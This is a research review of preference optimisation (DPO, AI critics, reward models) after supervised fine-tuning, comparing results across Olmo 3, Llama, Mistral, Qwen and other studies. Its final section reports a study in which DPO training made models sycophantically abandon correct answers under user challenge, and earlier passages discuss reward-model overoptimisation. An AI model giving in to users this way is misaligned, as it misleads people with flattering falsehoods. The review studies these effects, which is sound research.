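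Even at 2023 prices, Lee and colleagues put AI labels at about 6 cents each, including a written rationale and a comparison of the two responses in both orders. They estimated that human labels cost more than ten times as much. This is a good reason to replace human critics with models, but it doesn't show whether the same model would be more useful as a teacher.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

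A critic stronger than the teacher doesn't guarantee a gain. GPT-4 was well ahead of GPT-3.5, yet its feedback barely helped Llama 7B, and PPO with a reward model trained on GPT-4's labels improved Mistral 7B only a little.

A stronger critic is also not necessary for a gain over the starting model. Lee and colleagues' dialogue model improved using its own scores, and Geng and colleagues improved Tülu 3 with preference pairs made without a critic. The critic needs enough skill to separate the student's better answers from its worse ones, and the training method must tolerate the critic's errors. A stronger model usually has more of that skill, so the hypothesis works as a rule of thumb.

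Sharma and colleagues claimed that a critic stronger than the teacher is necessary for a harder result, a large gain over SFT on all prompts. The results of Lee and colleagues and of Tao and Li don't refute this, because neither group compared its models with students that had simply imitated more of a good teacher's answers. A direct test would keep a strong teacher fixed, vary only the critic from weaker to stronger than that teacher, and have each critic label the student's own fresh samples.

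## How base models differ in what they gain

In the 2024 study, Llama 7B was the only base model that gained little from GPT-4's feedback after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. Sharma and colleagues swapped the data between two models to find out whether Llama's own answers made uninformative training pairs or Llama was poor at learning from any pairs.

### Swapping the training pairs

Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, both already fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers, with DPO on the pairs built from the other model's answers. The table gives the AlpacaEval win rates and their standard errors in points.

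| Model trained | Student answers in the pairs | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Its own | 71.1% | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 7B's | 68.5% | 1.64 |
| Llama 7B | Mistral 7B's | 47.6% | 1.76 |
| Llama 7B | Its own | 45.0% | 1.76 |

Mistral finished 23.5 points ahead of Llama with either set of pairs, while each model scored only 2.6 points higher with Mistral's pairs than with Llama's. If the errors are independent, each 2.6-point difference has a standard error of 2.3 to 2.5 points, so either could be due to chance. The average of the two differences has a standard error of 1.7 points, or about 1.2 if each model's two scores have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, so Mistral's answers may make slightly better pairs for both models. On average, the models did exactly as well with each other's pairs as with their own, but the test could have missed a 2- or 3-point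 advantage from using their own.

The swap makes the first explanation unlikely. DPO on pairs that contained Llama's answers raised Mistral's win rate by roughly 12 points, from about 57%, so those pairs evidently carried a usable signal. Compression near the top of the scale can't explain Llama's small gain either, since its win rate was below 50%. If Llama had improved as much as Mistral did on its own pairs, it would have risen from about 30% to 45%.

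The 23.5-point gap is between final scores, so it overstates how differently the two models responded to DPO. Llama gained something from DPO and finished at 45%, so it must have started more than 11 points behind Mistral.

The test also doesn't rule out other explanations based on the data. One answer in every pair came from GPT-3.5, so the swap changed only the other answer. Neither dataset included answers from GPT-4 or fresh samples from the model being trained, and either might have helped Llama. Sharma and colleagues used a single DPO learning rate for every model, which may have suited Mistral better. They also didn't repeat the swap after SFT on GPT-4's answers, a setting in which feedback stopped helping the other base models too.

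How much a model gains from DPO, and how much the choice of data affects that gain, can differ from one model to the next. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two rounds of DPO on several models, using the model's own samples or outside answers in each round. The small model Phi-2 started with a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 5.8% and never exceeded 6.4%, whichever combination they used. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 24.6% and reached 27.8% after two rounds on outside answers, compared with 44.5% after two rounds on its own samples.

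### Preference training as classification

Sharma and colleagues conjecture that the base model matters so much because of the features it learned in pretraining. DPO trains a model to classify answers as preferred or rejected, which the model does using its internal representations, the numerical features it computes from the text. If those features track how useful an answer is, learning to classify the pairs may also improve what the model writes. A model with poorer features might separate the same pairs by their length or formatting and write no better afterwards.

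They suggest the same thing could limit the gains from feedback after SFT on GPT-4's answers. DPO may keep lowering its loss on the preference pairs without further improving the features that matter for following instructions.

This can be right only if classification is connected to what the model writes, and that connection is weaker than it sounds. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the preferred answer in a pair at least as much probability as the rejected one. On pairs from AlpacaFarm, the DPO-trained versions of Zephyr and Tülu 2 scored 54% and 53% after an adjustment for answer length, barely better than guessing. Perfect optimisation of the DPO objective would typically have given 97% or 98%.

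The DPO loss explains much of this, because it depends on how probabilities have *changed* since SFT. Suppose the starting model's log-probability for the rejected answer is higher by $c$. To reverse that ranking, DPO has to shift the difference by more than $c$, and at the point of reversal the loss on the pair is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value in the 2024 study, the loss must fall to 0.31 before a ranking with $c = 20$ reverses, and to 0.007 for $c = 100$. Whole answers can easily differ by this much because log-probabilities add up over hundreds of tokens. Chen and colleagues prove that even mild ranking errors in the starting model can be nearly impossible for DPO to correct, and found that it rarely reversed rankings in practice.

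This supports the idea that the starting model constrains the result, but doesn't show that representations are the reason. Zephyr also improved as a chatbot despite ranking the pairs poorly, so a model can write better without ranking correctly. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, then moved in opposite directions once the model was far from its starting point.

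A direct test of the conjecture would freeze several SFT models and train a linear classifier on each one's internal features to predict which of two answers GPT-4 prefers. Both answers should come from the same model, or the classifier could succeed by detecting which model wrote each one. If the conjecture is right, the classifier's accuracy on new pairs should predict which models gain most from DPO, even among models with similar SFT scores. If Llama's features predicted GPT-4's preferences as well as Mistral's did, that would be evidence against the conjecture. Repeating the test before and after DPO on a model fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers would check whether its features stop improving.

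### Larger models with the same critic

Llama 7B and Mistral 7B are the same size, so size can't explain the difference between them. Other experiments have varied the size of the model while keeping the critic fixed.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true scores and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised two language models, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, against one of the small reward models. Both language models had been through SFT on the human-written answers from InstructGPT. The larger one started with a higher true reward and gained less. Gao and colleagues measured reward, not win rate, so the smaller gain wasn't caused by a win rate approaching 100%.

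They had expected the larger model to exploit the small reward model's errors sooner. Instead, the true reward of both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the start. When they optimised by picking the best of $n$ samples, the true gain followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

which peaks at $d = a/2b$ with a height of $a^2/4b$. For the peak to get lower without moving, $a$ and $b$ have to shrink by the same factor. A narrower spread of quality among the larger model's answers could do this, but Gao and colleagues didn't measure that spread. They also found that the gap between the small reward model's scores and the true scores was nearly the same for both language models, whereas a simple narrowing should have reduced it. With only two sizes tested, the cause remains unclear.

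Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters imitating it. They found that reward optimisation behaves much like using noisy comparisons to choose among independent draws from a bell curve. Their scaling law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. If it also holds across language models, a model's size should affect its gain mainly by changing how widely its answers vary and how well the critic can tell them apart.

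In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested a much wider range of sizes, using GLM models with about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. They measured the average gain from reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and graduate-level science questions. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the gain fell from 4.4 points for the smallest model to 1.9 for the largest. Larger models also gained less with a 200-billion-parameter reward model.

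Larger models may gain less partly because they have fewer errors left to fix. The 9-billion-parameter model averaged about 32% on these tests before reinforcement learning, so its 4.4-point gain removed 6.5% of its errors. The largest model gained 1.9 points, which would remove the same share only if it had started at about 71%. That would be a very large lead, so having fewer errors probably isn't the whole explanation. Hou and colleagues suspect inaccurate rewards.

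Their results also show that the training itself can limit gains. Using the reward model to pick the best of several samples raised the smallest GLM model's scores much more than reinforcement learning did. The model could already produce better answers, and the reward model could identify them, but training didn't make them typical. This applies to reasoning tasks. On AlignBench, a test of general chat, the smaller of two reward models worked better.

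A judge's preference for long answers could also exaggerate how much small models gain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 study of DPO and similar methods, found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

Some small models gain little from DPO. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. SFT on about 283,000 labelled examples reached 89.87% accuracy, and DPO then raised it to 90.05%. They ran each setting once, and the difference is about the size of the sampling error on their 40,000 test examples.

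A simpler explanation for this result than the ceiling is that the preference pairs contained nothing the SFT labels hadn't already supplied. Each pair consisted of the correct label and the wrong one. Let $z$ be the correct label's log-probability minus the wrong one's. With only two possible answers, the SFT loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$. The preference loss that Feng and Yang give has no term for the starting model, so it is $-\log\sigma(\beta z)$, the same function with a rescaled input. This overlap also explains why preference training without any SFT did nearly as well, at 89.46%.

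The second task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, was less artificial but very small. DPO on 97 pairs raised a measure of textual overlap with the original poems by 0.19 points, less than the typical variation between random seeds.

### Different pretraining with the same SFT data

The cleanest comparison of pretraining keeps the SFT and preference data fixed. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Data is the Algorithm*. They fine-tuned both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the Tülu 3 SFT mixture, then ran DPO with identical settings on several preference datasets.

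Whether Llama or Qwen gained more depended on the preference data. On the Tülu 3 preference data, Llama's average over 14 benchmarks rose 3.9 points, from 50.1 to 54.0, and Qwen's rose 3.0 points, from 56.6 to 59.6. On UltraFeedback, Qwen gained 1.8 points and Llama 1.3. On a dataset of programming pairs, Qwen gained 1.6 points and Llama almost nothing.

The two models' gains differ more on individual skills than on average. Llama started far behind Qwen on the MATH benchmark and gained 10.6 points to Qwen's 6.9. Qwen started behind on following precise instructions and gained 10.0 points to Llama's 7.9. The model that started behind usually gained more, but Qwen gained more on the harder of two programming tests despite starting well ahead.

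Djuhera and colleagues applied the same preference data to six other open models that had been through their developers' own SFT. Across all eight models, the correlation between starting score and gain is 0.2 for the Tülu 3 preference data and 0.5 for the researchers' own mixture. With so few models, neither correlation is reliably different from zero, but both would be negative if strong SFT models always gained less.

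Two models with almost the same starting score could gain very different amounts. On the Tülu 3 preference data, SmolLM2 1.7B rose 1.3 points from 34.0, while OLMo 2 1B rose 4.3 points from 33.3. OLMo 2 7B gained 3.2 points, less than the 1B model, which matches the pattern in the GLM models. These differences could come from pretraining, SFT, or training settings that suited some models better than others.

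### Starting from an instruction-tuned model

Base models also differ in how much instruction tuning they have already had. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024), by Thakkar and colleagues, was an early test of the effect of this difference. They compared two pretrained models, the original Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, with their instruction-tuned versions, Vicuna and Mistral 7B Instruct. They trained each model with either SFT or DPO on two sets of helpfulness data, updating only a small set of added weights. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates, which are low because GPT-4 wrote the baseline answers.

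| Starting model | BeaverTails: SFT | BeaverTails: DPO | HH-RLHF: SFT | HH-RLHF: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 4.0% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 8.8% | 11.9% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.1% | 3.6% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 8.1% | 15.3% | 2.5% | 8.9% |

Thakkar and colleagues conclude that SFT suits pretrained models and DPO suits instruction-tuned ones. The BeaverTails results fit that rule, but on HH-RLHF, DPO did better than SFT even on the pretrained models, though their win rates were very low. In every case, DPO's advantage over SFT was greater when the model had already been instruction-tuned.

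This is consistent with the ceiling, which concerns models that all went through SFT before DPO. Here, half the models had no earlier instruction tuning. A model may need some SFT to benefit from preference data and still gain less from it as the SFT improves.

Some of DPO's advantage over further SFT may also come from SFT making models worse. *How2Everything* (2026) reports that further SFT raised scores for writing step-by-step instructions by about a point on two of three base models and lowered them slightly on the third. It lowered scores on all three instruction-tuned versions, by 1.2 points for Qwen3 4B, 2.9 for Qwen3 8B and 8.2 for OLMo 3 7B. This is probably because SFT trained the models to copy one version of each procedure, while any version without a critical failure earned credit. DPO can therefore outperform further SFT on an instruction-tuned model like these without improving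 the model.

Many comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models also change the preference data. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares DPO variants on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The base versions went through SFT on UltraChat and then trained on UltraFeedback's existing answers, while the instruction-tuned versions trained on pairs of their own answers. Since a strong model can learn far more from its own answers, any difference in gain could come from the starting model or the preference data.

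### The gains side by side

In the table below, "gain" means the score after preference training minus the score before it. The two rows from Thakkar and colleagues instead give DPO's score minus the score from SFT on the same data.

| Study | Base model | SFT source | Feedback source | Gain in points | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, on pairs with Mistral's answers | +14.4 | AlpacaEval |
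| Sharma and colleagues | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, on pairs with Llama's answers | About +12 | AlpacaEval |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Meta's instruction tuning | Small preference model, on own samples | +9.5 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Tülu 3 mixture | Tülu 3 preference data | +3.9 | 14 benchmarks |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | Tülu 3 mixture | Tülu 3 preference data | +3.0 | 14 benchmarks |
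| Hou and colleagues | GLM 9B | Developers' own SFT | 32B reward model | +4.4 | Three reasoning tests |
| Hou and colleagues | GLM 200B | Developers' own SFT | 32B reward model | +1.9 | Three reasoning tests |
| Thakkar and colleagues | Mistral 7B | None | BeaverTails preferences | −3.5 | AlpacaEval against GPT-4 |
| Thakkar and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | Mistral's instruction tuning | BeaverTails preferences | +7.2 | AlpacaEval against GPT-4 |
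| Feng and Yang | GPT-2 124M | Correct labels | Correct labels over wrong ones | +0.2 | Accuracy |

These gains are not comparable enough to rank the models. A point of win rate against an old OpenAI model is not equivalent to a point of accuracy on a mathematics test, and a judge can reward longer answers when an answer-checking program would not. Averaging over 14 benchmarks also dilutes a large change in one skill. For example, Llama 3.1's average gain of 3.9 points includes a gain of 10.6 on MATH and a loss of 1.3 on a test of multistep reasoning. The studies also differ in the amount of preference data, the training method, and whether the model learned from its own fresh samples.

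Comparisons within a study are safer. The two GLM rows differ mainly in size, the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 rows mainly in pretraining, and the last two Mistral rows mainly in earlier instruction tuning. None of these studies varied the strength of the SFT teacher, so they can't show which base models would reach the ceiling first.

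## Preference optimisation after imitation has stopped helping

Many studies of preference training never check whether more imitation would have worked as well. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for a model already trained on about 2.3 million answers from strong teachers. Further SFT on a new set of answers lowered all ten of the model's reported scores, while DPO with those same answers as the preferred responses raised seven of them.

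### The Olmo 3 recipe

The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 with its training data and intermediate checkpoints. The Think versions, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, write out long reasoning before they answer. The institute trained them with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

Two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the SFT answers. Many mathematics prompts appeared up to 16 times, with different solutions. For much of the programming and instruction-following data, the developers kept only answers that passed automatic checks.

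The preference data took much less work:

1. The developers collected 200,000 prompts, just under a tenth of them in mathematics.
2. Qwen3 32B answered each prompt, and its answer became the chosen one.
3. Qwen3 0.6B, a model about 50 times smaller, wrote the rejected answer.
4. The developers filtered the chosen answers by topic and removed those that mentioned another model's identity. They left the rejected answers alone, because a bad rejected answer might make the contrast more useful.
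5. They ran DPO for one pass, trying several learning rates and dataset sizes.

The developers relied on the quality-gap hypothesis of Geng and colleagues instead of having a model judge the answers. They had used a judge for earlier models, but that method needs answers from many different models, and few open models showed their reasoning.

The table compares further SFT with DPO on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model.

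| Benchmark | Qwen3 32B | SFT model | After more SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.8 | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 90.6 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 64.7 | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 78.2 | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 90.2 | 76.4 | 73.9 | 79.7 |
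| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 71.0 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 80.3 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| HumanEvalPlus (programming) | 90.9 | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 89.6 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 87.4 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Average | 83.2 | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

DPO improved on the starting model by 2.6 points on average and outscored further SFT on the same answers by 8.4. The rejected answers came from a model that averaged only 35.1.

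DPO also lowered some scores, by 4.5 points on IFEval, 1.1 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.6 on MMLU. When the developers evaluated the same model several times, its scores typically varied by about 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 points on these tests. The IFEval loss is therefore too large to be evaluation noise, while the other two are borderline.

The 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. DPO raised its AIME 2025 score from 66.2 to 70.7 and its LiveCodeBench score from 75.8 to 81.9, but lowered IFEval from 83.9 to 80.6.

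### Why more imitation hurt

Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that Qwen3 32B's answers were worse than the answers the SFT model had already been trained on. Many of those earlier answers had passed correctness checks, while the new ones had not been filtered this way. The new answers could therefore be worse even though Qwen3 32B beat the SFT model on all ten tests, because a model's benchmark scores don't measure the quality of a particular dataset it generates.

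The mix of prompts had also changed. Mathematics made up a much larger share of the original SFT data than of the preference data, so further SFT may have made the model forget some of what it had learned. DPO on the same prompts avoided most of those losses. Ettinger and colleagues list only one result for further SFT, so a lower learning rate might also have reduced them.

Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between SFT and DPO in reasoning models. One pass of SFT on answers from s1-7B made Nemotron-8B worse at mathematics. Using DPO to train Nemotron-8B to prefer those same answers over s1-3B's improved its mathematics about as much as DPO on correct and incorrect answers from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1.

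However, SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers still improved Nemotron, so the model had stopped gaining from one source of answers, not from imitation in general. The same may be true of Olmo 3, because its developers tested further SFT only on Qwen3 32B's answers. A better teacher or a stricter filter might have raised Olmo 3's scores again.

### Reinforcement learning from both starting points

A gain from DPO would matter less if the next training stage erased it, so Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning starting from each of the 7-billion-parameter SFT and DPO models. The average scores cover the same ten tests.

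| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

The DPO model began 2.6 points ahead and finished 2.2 points ahead. It finished higher on eight tests and lower on two, by 0.2 points on ZebraLogic and 0.5 on IFEval, both within the usual evaluation noise. Reinforcement learning also reversed the DPO model's decline in instruction-following, raising its IFEval score from 75.9 to 82.3.

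These are single runs, and about a third of the final lead comes from GPQA, the noisiest of the ten tests. The DPO model had also received more training in total. Extra reinforcement learning might have let the SFT model catch up, especially on tests that the rewards targeted directly. The two models ended up about equal on Omega, a mathematics test.

The choice of problems was a possible confound. The developers had removed problems that each starting model already found easy, so the two runs used different data. But the SFT model did about as well when they gave it the problems selected for the DPO model.

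The DPO model had lower entropy than the SFT model, yet it had a higher pass@k on both AIME tests, even with 32 attempts. DPO therefore made the model's usual answers more consistent and also helped it find correct solutions to problems where the SFT model often failed in every attempt.

### Judged pairs and pairs ranked by size

When a rule labels the larger model's answer as better, the pairs aren't AI feedback in the strict sense, because no critic compares the two answers. The Think results therefore show that preference optimisation can help after strong SFT, but they don't show that a critic's judgements can.

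Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, provides some evidence about critics. Its developers replaced SFT answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1, much as Sharma and colleagues had recommended in 2024. GPT-4.1 was then the critic for half of the main preference data, choosing among answers from a pool of models. For the other half, the developers again paired Qwen3 32B with Qwen3 0.6B.

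In their first attempt at the AI-judged half of the preference data, they upgraded both the judge and the models writing the answers, but the average score was no better than with the old Olmo 2 preference data. They suspected that nearly all the new answers were good, which left little contrast within each pair. So they included answers from weak models in every set and always used the worst answer as the rejected one.

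The averages below cover nine tests, and the other columns show four of them.

| Preference data | Average | BIG-Bench Hard | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| Olmo 2 data | 55.5 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| New judged pairs | 55.4 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| New judged pairs, wider gap | 57.4 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
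| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 57.6 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Both of the last two | 60.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

Pairs ranked by size helped mathematics most but lowered IFEval scores, as they had in the Think model. Judged pairs did better on IFEval and BIG-Bench Hard. Combining the two kinds of pairs kept most of the benefits of each.

About 70% of the combination's advantage over pairs ranked by size alone comes from one test, BIG-Bench Hard. Across the other eight tests, the advantage averages only one point. Ettinger and colleagues call the two signals complementary, which fits the scores, but the unexplained jump on BIG-Bench Hard makes the benefit look more general than it is.

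Widening the gap in the judged pairs also did not improve chat performance, as the AlpacaEval 2 score was 47.5 before the change and 47.0 after it. A developer who had measured only chat would have concluded that the first set of judged pairs already worked very well.

Both kinds of pairs favoured longer answers, so the developers limited the length difference in the chat pairs to 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores after DPO. But after reinforcement learning, the model trained on the shorter answers performed better, perhaps because it made better use of a fixed limit on answer length.

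### Other open recipes

Hugging Face had already used the same two Qwen models to generate training data for a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without long reasoning (*SmolLM3*, 2025). Qwen3 32B generated some of the SFT answers and the chosen answers in the reasoning preference pairs. Qwen3 0.6B generated the rejected answers. For answers without reasoning, the developers used the Tülu 3 preference data. They trained with anchored preference optimisation, a variant of DPO.

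SmolLM3's SFT teacher also wrote the preferred answers, as GPT-4 often did in the strict 2024 test. Hugging Face still reports that preference optimisation improved the model's mathematics, science, coding, chat and instruction-following. Performance on very long documents fell, which the developers attributed partly to the length limit on the preference data. They recovered the lost performance by averaging the model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint. They did not test more SFT on the preferred answers, so the improvements don't show that imitation had stopped helping.

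SmolLM3's largest reported gain was in instruction-following. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), reports a gain of 15 to 20 points on tests such as IFEval. Preference pairs from the same two Qwen models lowered Olmo 3's IFEval score, so SmolLM3's gain may have come from the Tülu 3 pairs or from a weaker starting point.

In *From Base to Reasoning Model*, Siri applied the SmolLM3 recipe to Llama 3.2 1B with less encouraging results. In reasoning mode, preference training left the score on grade-school mathematics at 37% and lowered GPQA from 27% to 21%. Random guessing on GPQA's four-option questions would score 25%, so that drop may mean little. With reasoning off, the preference-trained model scored 61% on IFEval, compared with 52% for the SFT model with reasoning on. Limited memory forced Siri to drop the longest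 examples, which probably removed much of the reasoning data.

*Sequent-Prover* (2026), a paper on formal logic, suggests that some gains from preference optimisation are mainly in reliability. In a 27-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the share of answers that passed verification by 4.6 percentage points. In a 4-billion-parameter version, the SFT and DPO models solved the same 7,213 of 7,254 problems at least once. Only the DPO model solved another 25, and only the SFT model solved another 8. But with so few problems left, neither model had much room to solve new ones. Olmo 3's AIME tests were hard enough to reveal gains in solving new problems.

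DPO can also fail where imitation works. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in existing code, where they must stop at exactly the right place. SFT on the chosen answers matched or beat the best preference method, while DPO on the same pairs collapsed. The paper suggests that DPO can reward any text that differs from the rejected answer, including text that runs past the end of the gap. Short, correct examples teach a model more directly where to stop.

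Even the Qwen pair doesn't help every model. It was one of the single-model pairs that, on average, did not improve the 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model used by Curci and colleagues. That model had not gone through Olmo 3's long reasoning SFT.

### How this fits with the 2024 result

Olmo 3 shows that preference optimisation can still improve a model after strong SFT, which rules out the broadest version of the ceiling. It doesn't overturn the result of the strict test, because almost everything about its training differed from that test's.

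The most important difference may be who wrote the rejected answers. In the 2024 experiments, the model being trained wrote one answer in each pair, so DPO probably resembled further imitation of GPT-4. Olmo 3's pairs contrasted answers from two other models, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, so DPO pushed it towards whatever the larger model did more often than the smaller one.

This could explain why SFT and DPO on the same answers had opposite effects. SFT teaches Olmo 3 all of Qwen3 32B's habits, including any that clash with what Olmo 3 had already learned. In DPO, habits that the two Qwen models share largely cancel, leaving the differences between a strong and a weak reasoner. That is an inference from the formula for DPO's best policy, and nobody has tested it by replacing the 0.6B model's answers with Olmo 3's own. Adding some student-written answers improved Pan and colleagues' results,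 so such answers aren't harmful in themselves.

The choice of rejected answers also changed the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers. Qwen3 32B's average score was 48 points above Qwen3 0.6B's but only 13 above the Olmo 3 SFT model's. Copying the 2024 design would have made the gap about a quarter as wide. Pan and colleagues varied the gap separately and gained little from widening it. The Instruct experiments do support a wider gap, but they also changed which models wrote the rejected answers.

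The starting models were hardly comparable, since the 2024 students had seen about 4,600 SFT answers and Olmo 3 had seen millions. If more SFT always left less to gain, Olmo 3 should have gained less, but no study has trained both kinds of model on the same preference pairs. Among Djuhera and colleagues' eight models, the stronger ones didn't consistently gain less.

The benchmarks differed as well. The 2024 study scored short chat answers, while the Think results come mainly from mathematics, programming and reasoning. But this can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also raised the released Think models' length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 43.9% to 50.6% at 7 billion parameters and from 69.1% to 78.6% at 32 billion. Rescoring the 2024 models on AlpacaEval 2 would show how much the choice of benchmark matters.

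The tests also differ in how they were tuned, which is less interesting but could matter a lot. Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates and amounts of preference data, and found that too much data lowered some scores. The strict test used a single DPO setting, and nobody has repeated it with a wider range of settings.

The critic's role is harder to settle from the two Olmo 3 experiments. In the Think experiment, preference optimisation beat further SFT on the same chosen answers, but it used no critic. In the Instruct experiment, training on pairs judged by a critic, which had also written some of the SFT answers, nearly doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score. But the comparison included no model fine-tuned on the chosen answers, and in Pan and colleagues' experiments such a model got almost all of DPO's gain on that benchmark.

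The judged pairs also contained answers from many models, some much better at chat than the student. Sharma and colleagues expected AI feedback to work better with such answers, so this result supports their explanation while also limiting their finding. The missing experiment would train one copy of the Instruct model on GPT-4.1's answers, another on GPT-4.1's labels, and a third on the chosen answers alone.

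### What else the student learns from the contrast

Preference pairs ranked by model size can transmit unintended differences. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced one such trait, sycophantic agreement, through Olmo 3 Instruct. They asked a model 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with one of 11 replies, such as "Are you sure?" They counted a switch to a wrong answer as sycophantic agreement.

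| Training after the Olmo 3 7B Instruct SFT stage | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on all the preference data | 31.6% |
| DPO on judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO on Qwen3 32B over 0.6B only | 38.1% |
| DPO on those Qwen pairs, reversed | 0.6% |
| SFT on all the chosen answers | 21.3% |

Reinforcement learning after DPO didn't remove the problem, and the final model's rate was still 33.0%. Blank and colleagues report 35% for the Qwen pairs in their text but 38.1% in their detailed results. Both figures are about three times the SFT model's rate.

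The student became far more sycophantic than either model that wrote its data. Qwen3 32B switched in only 13.6% of cases, and Qwen3 0.6B in 0.6%. The student had evidently learned the direction of the difference between them and gone well beyond both, as Llama did in Geng and colleagues' headings experiment.

Blank and colleagues checked this with 15 pairings of models from three families. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Model size itself wasn't the cause. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model was less sycophantic than the 7-billion-parameter one, and training the student to prefer the larger model's answers left its sycophancy rate at 11.9%, slightly below where it started.

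A search for examples that taught the behaviour directly found none. Only 11 conversations in the dataset had a user correcting a fact, and none of them showed the model giving in wrongly. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 examples that a detection method flagged as most responsible barely helped. The effect grew steadily with the amount of data, from 14.3% with 10,000 Qwen pairs to 33.0% with 100,000.

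Six other preference methods had the same problem as DPO, with rates between 32% and 45%. The problem also occurred in Tülu 3, as well as Olmo 3. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which a judge had labelled, lowered the model's rate from 11.4% to 7.0%, but the rate rose to 27.0% when Blank and colleagues kept the prompts and used answers from the two Qwen models. They recommend choosing answer-writing models with similar levels of sycophancy, or using a judge with a large and varied pool.

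The increase appeared only when the user didn't suggest another answer. When the user challenged an answer by suggesting a specific wrong option, the Olmo 3 SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, and the rate was 96.7% after DPO.
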